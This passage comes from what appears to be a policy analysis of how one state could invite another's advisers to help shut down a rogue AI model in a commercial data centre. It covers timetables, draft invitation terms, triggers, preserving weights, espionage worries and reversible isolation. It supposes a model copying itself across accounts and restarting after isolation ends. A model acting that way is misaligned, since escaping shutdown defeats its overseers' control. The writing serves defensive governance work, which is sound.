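This estimate could be too short or too long. Ukraine had already hosted three missions, so two governments starting from nothing might need longer. But Ukraine was preparing for an attack, and a government already under attack would hurry. A's prime minister could legally approve the mission by phone in ten minutes, but B's team would then arrive with no agreed rules on trade secrets, damage or who was in charge, and a cautious government might refuse to let it start.

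A can ask the operator to disconnect the customer on Monday morning rather than leave the system running for 37 days. Without outside help, though, its officials may not know whether the warning is genuine or which accounts matter. They might hesitate for days, or cut off the whole building, including the hospital's systems.

#### With a standing arrangement

Now suppose A and B agreed terms last year. The developer calls A's duty officer, whose number is in the arrangement. By 9.30 the officer has confirmed the warning with B's government and asked the operator to check its records. By 10.30 the operator has matched its records to the attacks, and the officer orders it to isolate that customer's machines but leave them switched on.

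The operator copies the machines' memory and logs. At 11 the developer's engineers join by video and recognise the same model running under two other accounts. The operator has halted all the jobs by early afternoon. B's advisers land on Tuesday and spend the rest of the week helping to look for copies.

No cyber mission has worked this fast, but some evidence supports parts of the timetable. In February 2022, an EU team said it could leave for Ukraine within 24 hours, although it apparently never went. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its model down. Anthropic was obeying its own government and withdrawing a model on its own service, so A's operator would probably need longer.

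A could instead ask B's team to stop the system. The team would arrive on Tuesday and then need accounts on the operator's systems and somebody to explain how the site works. It might halt the first job on Wednesday, two days after the operator could have. Remote access would remove the need to travel, but A would have to give a foreign government a way into a commercial data centre, which goes beyond anything a hunt-forward host is known to have allowed.

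Advisers are therefore the better choice in most cases, because the operator's staff are already there and know the machines. A team that acts itself is worth the delay and extra access only if the operator can't or won't act. Even then, A's police could take over the building and carry out the steps on the team's advice, if they had anyone with the skill.

### What the invitation would have to say

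*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements before an AI crisis, with a fixed core and other parts that governments would choose to suit the event. It cites an American-led draft on phasing out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The proposal is mainly meant for rules to govern AI after a crisis, but a host could prepare an invitation in the same way.

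Countries have rehearsed similar arrangements across a border before. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which compares the year's AI incidents with disaster response, describes Israeli and Jordanian responders who practised for an earthquake together and developed a joint procedure. A procedure for AI incidents would take longer to agree because it would have to protect companies' trade secrets, which earthquake rescuers rarely have to do.

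Under a standing arrangement, the invitation for a particular mission could be a page or two long. The terms below assume that A's operator acts, with help from foreign advisers.

| Term | What the invitation could say | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer or operator reports that it can't stop the system, and a second source confirms the activity | Inference |
| Who may call | One duty officer in each state, with a deputy | Inference |
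| Named facilities | The data centre and customer accounts; A's duty officer may add others | Adapted from the host's choice of networks |
| Permitted acts | Advisers may read agreed records and recommend steps, but not change anything | Adapted from observation and host-run remediation |
| Final order | A's duty officer gives it, and the operator carries it out | Adapted from host-run remediation |
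| Evidence | The operator saves memory and logs before cutting power, and records every copy | Inference |
| Confidentiality | Nobody takes model files or other customers' data out of the data centre | Adapted from the rule that malware leaves only with permission |
| Damage | B pays, up to a limit, for harm caused by its advisers' mistakes | Inference |
| Expiry | Advisers' access ends after 72 hours unless A renews it | Inference |

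The trigger for an invited operation is difficult to define. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what the system does. An official who waited for proof of that would probably act too late. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale. A rating like this could be the trigger instead, but analysts need time to produce one, and a duty officer needs facts she can check by phone.

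The trigger also shouldn't depend on one company's judgement. Perez found that existing rules often let the regulated company decide whether it has reached the threshold for stopping its system. A developer might delay a warning to protect its reputation or send a false one to hurt a competitor, and the second source would help guard against both.

South Korea shows why the arrangement should name one official. Under Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because many agencies share the power and no dedicated body organises its use. The sending state needs a quick decision too. ITPro reported that British hunt missions often require the defence secretary's approval. A minister in B's position would therefore have to delegate the decision or be available at night.

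The terms on permitted acts should cover the advisers' own AI tools. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the US Army's cyber command has planned an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, and its commander said that a human still oversees all their work. A host should insist on that oversight in writing, and might reasonably ban such agents from a data centre where one AI system is already out of control.

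Saving evidence can conflict with safety. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating records when the government orders a stop. Investigators need both to work out what happened, but the saved weights are a working copy of the dangerous system. The operator should therefore encrypt them and store them offline, perhaps with A and the developer each holding part of the key.

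The expiry date should apply only to the advisers' access. If the isolation also ended automatically on that date, a copy the advisers had missed could start again, as Gruetzemacher warned. Only A should be able to end the isolation, and it could do so in stages, as Anthropic did when it restored its models.

### The objections

If A can order its own operator to shut the system down, it should, as happens when foreign advisers help. But its power to give that order may be unclear. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of those in force covers the servers running an agent's program, the processors or the power supply. The survey left out general laws, so A's police might still be able to seize the machines under ordinary criminal law.

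A may also lack the knowledge to use its power well. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI, which two language models had sorted by type, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but something was missing, the missing element was usually legal authority. For systems that act on their own, however, 30 of the 35 cases lacked a technical means of stopping them.

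This is weak evidence about a rogue model in a data centre, because only six of those 30 cases involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. Still, it suggests that a legal power to order a shutdown may not be enough. A country with capable operators would still gain more from passing a clear shutdown law than from signing an agreement with B, but a country without such operators needs both the law and the agreement.

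Another objection, which is largely right, is that rivals would never admit each other's teams. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and the United States has little reason to restrict its own industry through an international agreement. Even Japan, an American ally, wouldn't let an American team work on its defence networks.

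*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposes that rivals verify each other's closure of data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. One side would still have to let the other check its data centres, but governments could plan these checks over months, whereas an emergency team would have to get in within hours.

Rivals could more realistically exchange warnings and technical evidence, with each government acting on its own territory. China has been preparing to act at home. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Invited teams would then be useful mainly between friendly states, as hunt-forward teams already are. This leaves a serious gap, because American teams could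 not follow a system that spread from an American data centre to a Chinese one.

The worry about espionage is harder to answer. A data centre may hold the models of several competing AI companies, and the visitors might work for an intelligence service or a competitor. The usual hunt-forward practice is to share samples with federal agencies and private companies, as Nakasone described in Task & Purpose's *'Hunt Forward' cyber teams have deployed to 24 countries, including Ukraine*. If the sample were a model's weights, sharing it could give a company's main product to its competitors and put a dangerous system on more computers.

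Host-run remediation helps here, because advisers who only read selected records on the operator's screens don't need to copy a model. They could still learn how a competitor trains its models or which customers use the most computing power. A could keep out the developer's commercial staff, require the other advisers to sign confidentiality agreements and let the operator remove customers' names from the records. A government that still doesn't trust B should ask another country for help, or accept advice only by video.

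Finally, the shutdown might be a mistake. The developer might confuse its own model with a customer's lawful copy of a similar one, or the real attacker might be sending its traffic through an innocent company's account. The customer might also be another state's intelligence service. Hartman said that American missions in Ukraine and Lithuania stayed on friendly networks and should not provoke an escalation, according to BloombergQuint's *U.S. Sent Cyber Team to Lithuania Over Russia Hacking Threat*. That reassurance would be much weaker if responders had disabled a system run by a third country.

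A can limit the harm from a mistake by starting with reversible steps. Six hours of isolation might cost an innocent customer a lot of money, but the operator can reconnect the machines once somebody spots the error. Nobody can restore a model after deleting the only copy. The duty officer could therefore have the power to order isolation once a second source confirms the warning, while a judge or minister would have to approve any deletion.
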